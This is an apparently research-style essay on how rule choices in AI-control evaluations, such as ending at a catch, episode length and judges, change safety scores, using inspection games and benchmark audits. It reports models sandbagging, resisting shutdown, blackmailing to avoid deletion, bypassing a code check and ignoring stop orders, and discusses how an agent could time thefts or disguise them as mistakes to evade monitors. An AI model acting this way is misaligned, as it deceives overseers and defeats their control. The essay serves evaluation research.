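The fine represents what follows from a catch. If inspections always detect violations and the fine is nine times the gain, inspecting one time in ten is enough. If the fine equals the gain, the inspector has to inspect half the time. With no fine at all, the inspector has to inspect every time, and if inspections sometimes miss, even that leaves the violator with a profit. A company that only ever blocks the bad action is in this last position. It has to check everything, because an agent loses nothing by trying. (Whether an AI agent would treat removal as a loss is another matter.)

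Other inspection games are played over many periods. In an early model by Dresher, the inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, while the other side counts the inspections. The game ends if the inspector discovers a violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends this model to several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. The thief keeps the earlier rewards even if the inspector catches him later.

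With n periods and m inspections left, and a penalty of b times the reward for a violation that the inspector catches, the inspector should inspect now with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. The formula applies as long as there are fewer inspections than periods. With a single inspection left it reduces to 1 / (n + b). A company with five nights, one audit and b = 1 should therefore audit on the first night with probability 1/6. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 1/5 on the second night, 1/4 on the third and 1/3 on the fourth, and it always audits on the fifth if the audit is still unused.

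The formula doesn't depend on how many thefts the agent plans or how many it has already got away with. This is useful because an inspector who stayed away last night doesn't know whether anything happened. Von Stengel also studies a version of the game where a discovered violation harms both sides. He finds that if the inspector can commit to the schedule in advance, the agent obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

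Kuhn, Sakaguchi, and Ferguson and Melolidakis studied games that continue after a catch. A case with two nights and one audit shows how continuing play changes the company's audit plan. The agent gains 1 for each theft it gets away with and loses 1 for each one the audit catches. Let p be the chance that the company audits on the first night.

If a catch ends the game, stealing on the first night is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. An agent that isn't caught won't steal again on the second night, because the company is certain to use its remaining audit then. If the agent waits instead, it can steal safely on the second night only when the company has already used its audit, so waiting is worth p. The two options are equal at p = 1/3, where the agent expects to gain 1/3.

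If play continues after a catch, an agent caught on the first night loses 1 but then steals safely on the second, for a net gain of 0. Stealing on the first night is now worth 1 − p, and waiting is still worth p. The company has to audit on the first night half the time, and the agent expects to gain 1/2.

However, an agent that wants to steal only once gains nothing from the second chance, and the best plan against it is still 1/3. So when play continues, the company needs to know how much the agent wants to steal. The models of Kuhn and the others also assume that the inspector learns about every violation after each period, even without inspecting. Von Stengel doubts that a real inspector would have this knowledge.

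A rule that ends the game at a catch calls for a different audit schedule than one that lets play continue, so an evaluator can't measure the effect of switching rules by re-scoring games that ended at a catch.

Inspection games are also of little help in judging intent. Kolokoltsov and colleagues survey versions in which the inspector misses violations or raises false alarms. But the inspected party in these models always chooses whether to violate, so nobody breaks a rule by accident.

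### The UK auditing game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether auditors could tell models that hide some of their ability during tests from models that don't. In the game, a red team prepared five models. Two hid ability, and the red team had to show that each scored at least 10 percentage points below its true level on at least one task. The other three performed honestly, though two had harmless odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument.

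The blue team of three or four people did not know which models were which or how the red team had trained them. They could compare each model with a weaker one they knew to be honest, but not with the other models they were auditing, because a real auditor would usually have only one. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In a second phase they had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

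The blue team stated the probability that each model was underperforming on purpose. To win, they had to give at least 90 per cent to each of the two guilty models and at most 50 per cent to each of the three innocent ones. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The table shows the blue team's verdicts.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
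|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase, the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit for use.

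A test with only underperforming models would have missed both the blue team's improvement and its worst failure. The team caught one of the two underperformers in each phase, so its detection rate was 50 per cent both times. The improvement came from clearing Maple, and the worst failure was accusing all three honest models in the first phase. Anthropic's earlier game with a hidden objective had a blinded blue team but no innocent models, so it could not have revealed false accusations.

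A blue team can also reach the right verdict on a model while being wrong about what it did. In the first phase, the blue team was most suspicious of Oak, at 92 per cent, on a set of reasoning problems where Oak was performing normally. The team gave 75 per cent for the hacking task, where Oak did underperform. The overall verdict still counted as correct.

Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for a guilty model. Consistent with this, every accusation is just above 90 per cent, and both acquittals in the second phase are at 49, just below the limit. Re-scoring the probabilities by squared error, which rewards accuracy more finely, gives an average of 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 per cent for every model. But under a rule that penalised overconfidence,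 the same people with the same evidence would probably have given different probabilities.

Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate because they had only one blue team and ten models, five of which were deliberately easier ones from a trial game. One catch out of two in the final game is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The result also depended on the time limit. The blue team ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking task, and later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points, probably enough for the team to catch it. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, value the exercise for exposing how methods fail.

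Even a perfect result would not have established intent, because the blue team was looking for hidden ability, and a model can have that without any plan to deceive. Taylor and Bloom suspect that their models had learned to underperform as a kind of reflex and did not think of themselves as holding back.

In some cases the company can act without deciding whether a model underperformed on purpose. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both models that had done so. Because this training sometimes improved honest models too, it was a poor way to detect deliberate underperformance, but a company that only wanted to measure a model's abilities would not need to know whether the model had been hiding them. The AI Security Institute still considers detection important, because a model that underperforms on purpose may be deceptive in other ways.

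### Resisting shutdown, or finishing the job

Several recent studies tested whether models that appeared to misbehave had simply misunderstood. In the best-known case, Schlatter and others at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models avoided the shutdown and continued with the problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. The models may have been following instructions rather than trying to survive, because the researchers had also told them to solve the problems, and shutting down would have prevented that.

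Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* and varied the instructions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the problem that would trigger its shutdown.

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning to allow a shutdown | 84% |
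| Shutdown takes priority, with directions on how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

A drive to survive should have made the model resist in the last two conditions, especially when it learned that the company would wipe and replace it. Instead it complied in both, as expected if conflicting instructions had caused the earlier resistance. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. These results count heavily against a strong survival drive in this setting, though 1,000 runs without resistance would still be compatible with a resistance rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

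Part of the 93 per cent in the first condition is also due to the scoring rule. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a model as non-compliant if it looked at a file before complying, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The stricter rule is good for detecting hesitation, but reporting its result as the share of runs in which the model tried to avoid being shut down would be misleading.

Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain. In Palisade's study, an instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others. Thorstad points out that Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining resistance, and that the test involved no significant harm.

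Some readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that the behaviour could be dangerous without a survival instinct. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so a model that resists in order to finish its maths problems is following exactly the reasoning they fear. The reply was that a model which takes its goals from its instructions can also take its limits from them, which makes it much safer than one with a lasting goal of its own. The two sides disagree about whether people will be able to set those limits reliably as models become more capable. Both could accept a score that records the model as having resisted, but they dispute what the resistance predicts about other situations.

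*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying behaviours for which investigators found more innocent explanations, including this one. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 threatened blackmail in 86 per cent of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18 per cent after researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider how the situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The instruction explains most of the blackmail, but 18 per cent is still high.

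### Testing for intent

The methods in these studies would also help an employee who has just caught an agent. *Model Incrimination* (2026) recommends reading the model's reasoning to find possible explanations, then changing the situation to test them. Because nobody knows a model's true motive, the researchers look for agreement among several independent experiments.

One model they tested, the Chinese Kimi K2 Thinking, had to add an automatic check to a software project. The check blocked the model's own work because the project already contained many errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors, as they would expect if it was avoiding effort. They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it had cheated should have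 preferred a narrow review, but Kimi never showed this preference. The researchers concluded that it was lazy and found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned, though it may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

A model's own explanation of its behaviour is weaker evidence than an experiment. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email and gave it a legal file showing that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed its concerns in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethical content from the file cut this to 35 per cent, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several possible motives together. Anthropic also withdrew an early judgement about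 several 2026 incidents because it had relied too much on what its models wrote about their own beliefs.

Some investigations do not end in an innocent explanation. *Why do models task game* describes newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, that keep going after being told to stop or override explicit instructions to undo their work. Confusion about priorities doesn't explain this behavior well, though an excessive drive to finish the task might.

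When the evidence is unclear, the evaluator needs a default. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real AI incidents, tells its AI classifier to assume an ordinary error when it is uncertain. This reduces false accusations but will miss some real scheming. AI judges may lean the same way without being told to. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared a model's explanations of human behaviour with people's own explanations of it. The model almost never suggested a competitive motive unless the story mentioned a grudge, in which case it did so 55 to 93 per cent of the time. If it judges AI agents in the same way, it will tend to clear any agent whose record contains no obvious motive.

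Gupta and colleagues propose matching the claim to the evidence. A count of harmful acts supports a claim about behaviour. A claim that the behaviour reliably causes harm in realistic use needs evidence of that harm, and a claim about intent needs experiments that change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations. They accept that waiting for proof can be dangerous, and that weaker evidence may justify closer monitoring or further investigation. The server company could therefore suspend its agent on an 18 per cent suspicion without claiming that the agent meant to steal anything. In a test, the evaluator could record the suspension separately from the verdict on intent, so that a cautious blue team could get credit for acting without exaggerating its confidence.

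A test that scores verdicts on intent has to include agents that do the same harm for different reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a trial version, based on a SHADE-Arena task, in which both agents send money to the wrong email address. One is following secret instructions, and the other does it because the researchers changed the address in its records. The investigator has to build a convincing case that the first agent is misaligned without also reaching that verdict on the second.

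Such a test would also have to account for agents that adapt to the audit rule. A commenter on *Why did my model do that* expects reasoning models to get away with seeming confused more often. If the company removes agents that meant harm and keeps those that made mistakes, a malicious agent has a reason to make its thefts look like mistakes. Recorded play from a game that ended at the first catch would contain little of this disguise, because an agent in that game had nothing to gain from a good excuse.

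## Checking whether a conclusion survives other rules

Suppose the server company has to choose between two arrangements of its monitor and access limits. Defender A, the original arrangement, catches the agent at 4 per cent of steps, while a theft succeeds at 1 per cent. Defender B has tighter access limits and a weaker monitor, so it catches the agent at only 0.5 per cent of steps, but a theft succeeds at 0.4 per cent. To find out which is safer, the evaluator can run a sensitivity analysis, which means calculating the scores under several reasonable sets of rules and seeing whether the same defender always wins.

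### Two defenders in six cells

The table gives the race model's safety scores for games that end at the first catch and for games in which the company only blocks the action and the agent carries on. A game without a theft counts as a blue-team win.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A catch ends play** | | | |
| Defender A | 92.0% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Defender B | 96.2% | 83.8% | 62.8% |
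| **Play continues** | | | |
| Defender A | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| Defender B | 96.1% | 81.8% | 44.9% |

Defender A leads in one of the six cells. If play continues after a catch, A never leads, whatever the game's length, because only the theft rate matters and A's is two and a half times B's. If a catch ends play, B leads in games of up to 62 steps and A leads in longer ones. In very long games of this kind, the score depends only on the ratio of catches to thefts, so A scores 80 per cent and B scores 56.

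B leads in five of the six cells, but that doesn't make it the safer choice, because the evaluator chose which cells to include. Adding two rows for games that end at a catch, one leaving out unfinished games and one counting them as red-team wins, would have put A ahead in all six new cells and in seven of the twelve overall. The company should use the cell that resembles its own plans. It should choose A if it would retire an agent at the first catch and otherwise keep it for a year, and B if it tends to block the action and carry on.

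Suppose that a catch ends play and that some of the company's jobs last 50 steps and others 200. B leads by 2.3 points on the short jobs and A by 17.2 on the long ones, so B has the better average only if more than 88 per cent of the jobs are short. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, similarly calculates how far the mix of tasks in public rankings of AI agents would have to shift before the leader lost its lead. Such a threshold is often more useful than a list of cells, since a manager may not know the exact share of short jobs but can usually say whether it is above 88 per cent.

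### From the log to a range of scores

To make such a table from real play, the evaluator first logs every step of every episode, then lists the defensible alternatives for each rule and re-scores the log under all of them. If a new rule would have changed how the teams played, the evaluator replays the game, starting both defenders from the same random seeds. The report then gives the range of scores and any changes in rank.

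To rescore games under other rules, an evaluator needs a log of each command the agent sent, whether the command ran, what harm the agent had done by that step, the monitor's suspicion score, and what any audit found. A log of only wins and losses is almost useless for this. Keeping the suspicion scores as well as the alarms lets readers rescore the games with a different alarm threshold.

An alternative rule is defensible if somebody could justify it from a real deployment. A 500-step server game is defensible because the agent will work for months, and so is a 30-step game if the company restarts the agent every 30 steps. The evaluator should list the alternatives before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to justify whichever rule gives the preferred answer.

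The check should also vary choices that don't look like rules, such as the wording the agent sees. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, changed only this wording in three security benchmarks and kept the attacks and scoring fixed. One benchmark gave its harmful tools names such as "DNSPoisoning". Replacing these with neutral names such as "DNSConfiguration" raised the attack success rate by 11.7 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a second benchmark, replacing neutral names with threatening ones lowered the rate by 11.0 and 4.1 points, respectively. For GPT-5-mini, new neutral names of the same length and format produced 8.5 of the 11.0 points, so most of that drop does not seem to come from the agent avoiding alarming names. On AgentDojo, the third benchmark, the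 attack success rate hardly changed, but the agent did worse on ordinary tasks that needed the renamed tool.

A conclusion can also depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the possible groups of seven models show a correlation above 0.5 between two safety scores, but these correlations may not hold across all 18 models.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 benchmarks and re-scored stored results with different rules for combining the checks on each task. It found that an agent that passes many of the checks can still have a success rate near zero if the rule requires it to pass every one. If a change of rule affected all agents' scores alike, a company could still choose the same agent, but it might reach a different conclusion about whether any of them is good enough.

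Changing the scoring rule can also change the order of the agents. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight entries that appear on two benchmarks for making code faster. Under their own scoring rules, the benchmarks rank 9 of the 28 pairs of entries differently. That number falls to 6 when both use the first benchmark's rule and rises to 11 when both use the second's. Using the same rule therefore doesn't guarantee the same ranking, and much of the difference must come from the tasks.

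*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) is a good model for reporting. It recalculates its ranking of agents under 11 other scoring formulas. For each formula, it lists how closely the new ranking matches the original, how many of the top three agents remain in the top three, the largest change in any agent's rank, and how many agents move at least two places. Control evaluations often give results for more than one monitor or number of attempts, but a full comparison across win conditions, episode lengths and audit rules does not appear to be standard practice.

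Even a short table of results by condition can show differences that a total hides. The second CAGE Challenge ranked programs by their total loss, and Kiely and colleagues give the results for each game length and attacker with 95 per cent intervals. The top two programs tied against the informed attacker at 30 steps. At 100 steps, the runner-up lost between 11.0 and 11.8 points to that attacker and the winner lost between 13.5 and 14.0. The winner came first overall because it did better against the exploring attacker, losing about 16.6 points at 100 steps compared with the runner-up's 19.4. If the organisers had used only the informed attacker, the runner-up would have finished ahead of the winner.

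### Why re-scoring can mislead

The recorded teams chose their moves to do well under the old rules. The lower rows of the six-cell table are based on the assumption that the agent behaves the same way whether a catch removes it or only blocks one action. A red team would probably take more risks if a catch only blocked one action.

Suppose the agent facing defender A can play cautiously, with the rates used so far, or boldly, which doubles the theft rate to 2 per cent of steps but quadruples the catch rate to 16 per cent. In a 50-step game that ends at a catch, the cautious agent succeeds 18.5 per cent of the time and the bold one 11.1 per cent, so a sensible red team plays cautiously and the log contains only cautious play. Re-scoring that log as if play continued after a catch gives a safety score of 60.5 per cent. But if the evaluator replays the game under the new rule and tells the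 red team about it, the red team will switch to bold play, and the score will fall to 0.98^50, or 36.4 per cent.

If only the red team adapts to the new rule, re-scoring the recorded games can overstate safety but not understate it. The red team can always repeat its old moves, so its best play under the new rule is at least as successful as the recorded play. If the blue team also adapts, the true safety score could be higher or lower than the re-scored one. For example, the blue team might lower its monitor's alarm threshold once a false alarm no longer means losing the agent.

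Replaying every cell can take a lot of work, and some cells don't need it. If the red team is a fixed script, as in the CAGE Challenges, changing the points for disruption can't affect its moves, though it could affect how people train the defenders. Changing the judge after the game doesn't affect play unless the players expected a particular judge. The evaluator should use replays to test rules the players could have exploited, starting with the cells where a modest change in the score would reverse the decision.

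### Telling a change of rule from luck

Defender B's lead of 2.3 points at 50 steps is an exact result of the model, but it would be hard to detect in a real test. With 100 independent episodes per defender, the 95 per cent interval on the difference would extend about 10.5 points either way. Narrowing it to 2.3 points either way would take about 2,100 episodes per defender.

Paired seeds can reduce the number. A seed is the starting value from which a computer generates its "random" choices, so two runs with the same seed can have the same updates to install, the same crashes and the same opening moves by the red team. If σA and σB are the standard deviations of the two defenders' results and r is the correlation between their results on the same seed, the average difference over n pairs has the variance

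(σA² + σB² − 2r × σA × σB) / n.

With r = 0.5 and similar standard deviations, the company needs half as many episodes as without pairing. With r = 0 pairing doesn't help, and with a negative r the company needs more episodes. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) used pairing to compare policies in a simulated economy and found systematic differences that the same number of independent runs did not establish.

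Many published differences are too small to detect reliably with the number of runs used. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that an evaluator typically needs about 9 complete runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Huang compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and counted an entry as a clear winner only if it led by at least 2 points and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Only 5 of the 45 pairs had a clear winner that remained so when every software project counted equally. In 39 pairs the difference was too small or too uncertain, and in the remaining pair the result depended on how much weight each project got.

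### The audit of CAGE Challenge 4

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) is an unusually thorough check of the fourth CAGE Challenge, a contest in which a team of five defending programs guards a simulated company network against a scripted attacker for 500 steps. The team loses points when the simulated employees lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts something. Researchers compare new defenders with two older ones, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, because only their developers released the code and the trained programs. The four groups that beat KEEP in the contest released neither.

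The researchers first reproduced the published scores. KEEP averaged −191.34 in their runs, compared with a published −193.68, and H-MARL averaged −131.34, compared with −129.53. For most of the audit, they used 100 episodes with shared seeds, in which KEEP lost 187.32 points per episode and H-MARL lost 136.43, a gap of 50.89 points.

The simulator deducts a point each time a defender orders a machine restored to a clean state, but the challenge's published reward tables do not list this penalty. KEEP gave 77.46 such orders per episode, so the penalty makes up 41.4 per cent of its loss. H-MARL gave 37.20, and the difference accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between them. Rice and colleagues call this an accounting split, which shows where the points went but not why KEEP restores more machines. Without the penalty, H-MARL's lead in these episodes would shrink to about 10.6 points. Penalising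 restoration is reasonable in itself, and the second CAGE Challenge did so openly. But most of H-MARL's lead here comes from the difference in restore orders, so it should not be read as 51 points' worth of better protection.

The simulator penalizes a team for ordering a restoration even when it ignores the order. A restoration takes five steps, and if a defending program gets another order while it is busy, the simulator drops that order without an error message. Both defenders check whether a program is busy before giving an order. When the researchers switched off H-MARL's check, its loss rose from 136.43 to 282.41 points, although it carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes and so protected the network equally well. KEEP's loss rose by 99.58 points without its check, which would have left the two defenders only 4.49 points apart.

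Rice and colleagues also trained KEEP from scratch with and without the check, using four pairs of seeds. The version trained without it was ahead in every pair after 100 rounds of training, but was behind in every pair after 200 and stayed behind until the comparison ended at 400. At 400 rounds, it lost an average of 707.6 points even with the check switched on for the test, while the version trained with the check lost 457.8. Switching on the check only for the test was therefore a poor guide to how a program trained with it would perform. There were only four pairs, and removing the check also changed how the training assigned credit for actions, so the charge may not be the main cause of the difference.

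**Sampling noise.** The contest's evaluation script sets the seeds for the network but not for the defender's own random choices, which account for an estimated 88.9 per cent of the variation between KEEP's episodes. KEEP's average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two runs of the same program on the same networks differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. The leaderboard doesn't show how much their scores vary, but if they vary as much as KEEP's, that gap is too small to tell which entry is better. Testing both defenders on the same networks would narrow the confidence interval for the difference between their scores by only about 6 per cent, even if each network were equally hard for both.

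Another convention is whether the defender chooses its actions at random. The same trained version of KEEP lost 187.32 points when it picked actions at random according to its learned probabilities, and 552.22 when it always took the most probable action.

Rice and colleagues also wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which concentrates more on disruption. Against it, KEEP lost 1,115.65 points and H-MARL lost 842.76, each about six times its loss against the standard attacker. H-MARL still did better than KEEP, but a conclusion about supervision changed. The researchers had added an automatic supervisor that knew which machines the attacker held and ordered them restored. It improved KEEP's score by 12.5 points against the standard attacker, which could have been chance, and by 625 against Wrecker. An evaluator who used only the standard attacker might have discarded the supervisor as useless.

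The audit also overturned the researchers' own conclusion that H-MARL was harder to direct than KEEP. They had based it on tests in which the supervisor gave orders without checking whether a program was busy. In those tests, the supervisor recovered 49 per cent of the extra damage that Wrecker did to KEEP but only 14 per cent of the extra damage to H-MARL. When it waited until each program was free, it recovered 67 per cent for KEEP and 59 per cent for H-MARL. Most of the apparent difference arose because H-MARL's programs were busy more often.

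Some papers also report a defender's recovery precision, the share of its restorations that were correct. KEEP's precision is 45.6 per cent if a restoration counts as correct only when the attacker was on the machine just before the restoration finished. It is 71.6 per cent if the defender only needs to have seen an alert about the machine since last cleaning it. The second definition is generous, because only about 28 per cent of machines with such an alert were under the attacker's control at any given step. The developers of ACDZero, a newer defender, published a precision of 61 per cent for KEEP and 71 per cent for their own program. They didn't explain what they counted as correct, so the figures don't show which program recovers machines better.

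High precision also doesn't imply a good score. A simple rule that restored machines the attacker held was right 65.2 per cent of the time by the stricter definition, much more often than KEEP, but it scored 333 points worse because it sent hundreds of orders to busy programs and lost points for every one. When the researchers made it wait until the programs were free, it carried out the same actions and finished 5.5 points behind KEEP, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

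**What to disclose.** These problems went unnoticed partly because the contest's log leaves out the points lost at each step and the true state of the network. Rice and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a score to state:

- which trained program and version of the code they used, and whether they retrained it;
- how the program chooses its actions, the seeds, the number of episodes, and what any "±" measures;
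- what they scored, on which scenario and by which rule, including what makes a restoration correct;
- which attacker the defender faced;
- whether their action counts cover orders given or actions carried out, and how many restorations there were of each kind.

They checked the contest leaderboard and the tables of four 2026 papers for the first four items, and none of the five had all four. The audit covers only one simulator and two defenders, so other benchmarks may not have the same faults. But the list takes only a paragraph to fill in, and most of it applies equally to a test of the server company's monitor.

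### Different instructions for the red team

The audit had to separate several causes at once. Some other studies change only one element, which makes the effect easier to attribute. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, varied what an automated red team was told to look for. They took five sets of instructions that companies, universities and a government institute had written for human red teams, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version against each of five target models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A single AI judge scored them all.

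| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The averages for each level of detail hide opposite trends across types of harm. More specific instructions reduced the success rate for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy, but the most specific ones produced the highest rate for psychological harm. The level of detail also changed comparisons between target models. For autonomy harm, broad instructions gave success rates of 26.6 per cent against Mistral-Small and 23.8 per cent against an older Mistral model, while very specific ones gave 21.4 and 9.7 per cent. An evaluator using broad instructions would have called the two models nearly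 equal, while one using very specific instructions would have found that attacks on Mistral-Small succeeded more than twice as often.

Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17 per cent success rate to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. The kind of harm the red team looks for therefore affects its success nearly as much as the model it attacks. The results for examples and definitions are less certain because they come from comparing only five original texts, which also differ in other ways. But the researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model as the attacker and as a target.

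A low success rate may reflect poor instructions. If publishing the exact instructions might help real attackers, an evaluator can still report their length, the harms they named and whether they contained examples.

### Different rules for who bears the loss

In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), the players knew about each rule change and could respond to it. Three AI agents each hold some resources and choose how much to give to a shared fund. If the fund falls short of a target, a rule decides which agent is eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with five rules and seven populations of agents, each population based on a different model. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for four of the models.

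| Model | Everyone, but only at the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

In each of the seven populations, the best and worst rules differed by 22 to 58 percentage points. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four other models, including the last two in the table. An evaluator who tested only Gemini 3 Pro would have recommended a rule that eliminated more than half of the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

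Part of the effect comes from the rules themselves rather than the agents' choices, because some rules penalize a shortfall more heavily than others. Chen also simulated a group that always tries to cooperate but occasionally makes mistakes. Its rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 4 to 79 per cent depending on the rule, even though the group behaved the same way under each.

A further experiment with GPT-5.1 separates the agents' choices from the harshness of the rules. Chen kept the payoffs the same and changed only whether the text of the rule named the poorest agent as the one to be eliminated. In single-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 81 per cent of the time when the text named it and 22 per cent when it didn't. Over repeated rounds, leaving the poorest agent unnamed protected it less, because the agents worked out the hidden rule from who had been eliminated. Re-scoring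 the anonymous games could not have predicted the 81 per cent. The result suggests that a red-versus-blue test could depend on how the evaluator words the consequences of a catch, as well as on the consequences themselves.

### Different rulings on the same dice

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, took the opposite approach and kept the moves fixed. The study uses nine recorded games of a policy exercise in which players propose actions and state how likely each is to succeed. An adjudicator turns each proposal into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein replaced the adjudicator but kept all 378 actions and the original dice rolls.

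In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and rolled a 10. The exercise's rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to use its own judgement, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 results reached under the rulebook, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because most of these changes cancelled out, the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have missed four-fifths of the changes. A safety score can likewise stay about the same when a new judge moves wins from one kind of attack to another.

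The same judge can also give different results when it is run again. When Epstein ran the same judge twice, 3 to 6 per cent of the results changed if the judge had to start from the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent changed if it could choose any number. Replacing one judge with another company's model changed only about 3 percentage points more of the results than a repeat run did, and that difference is uncertain because it comes from nine games. An evaluator should therefore run the old judge again before attributing a different score to the new one.

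The changes affected the exercise's published conclusions very differently. One conclusion, that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first run and failed in one game on one repeat. Another, that the next generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work, depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in as many as nine under other adjudicators, and the result changed whenever Epstein ran the same judge again. Conclusions that depend on fewer rulings seem easier for a different judge to overturn, though Epstein offers this only as a hypothesis based on four conclusions.

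Epstein kept the moves fixed because a player who failed in the second round would otherwise do something different in the third, making it impossible to tell which later changes came from the adjudicator. As a result, the study can't show how a whole game would have turned out. It also can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human judged the same actions.

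The server company's evaluator can count rulings in the same way. A safety score of 90 per cent may be based on 100 judged episodes, while a claim that the monitor is weak against thefts from the backup server is based on only three. Somebody should read those three records before the company buys a new monitor for its backups.

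## Matching the rules to the stakes of a deployment

Re-scoring a test shows which rules affect its conclusion, but the server company still has to decide which rules describe its own servers. That depends on whether the company can undo the harm, whether one success does all the damage or many small ones have to add up, and how quickly employees can stop the agent. It also depends on whether they would withdraw the agent, fix the fault or do nothing after catching it, and on how much work the agent will do before anyone reviews it.

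### Two detectors

Suppose the company is choosing between two detectors. Detector X catches 80 per cent of harmful acts at once, before they do any damage, and never finds the rest. Detector Y catches every harmful act, but only after 20 steps. If late catches earn full credit, Y scores 100 per cent and X scores 80. If only catches within five steps count, X still scores 80 per cent and Y scores zero. Neither rule accounts for the size of the damage, so the company can't yet tell which detector to buy.

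The table gives the average damage per harmful act for each detector, and for the two together.

| How the act does damage | X | Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit per step for 100 steps | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 unit per step for 1,000 steps | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 units at the first step, then none | 20 | 100 | 20 |

X alone always lets through a fifth of the possible damage, because it misses one act in five and nothing else stops that act. Y alone limits gradual damage to 20 units however long the act could have lasted, but it does not help when the first step does all the damage. With both detectors, X stops four acts in five and Y ends the remaining one after 20 steps.

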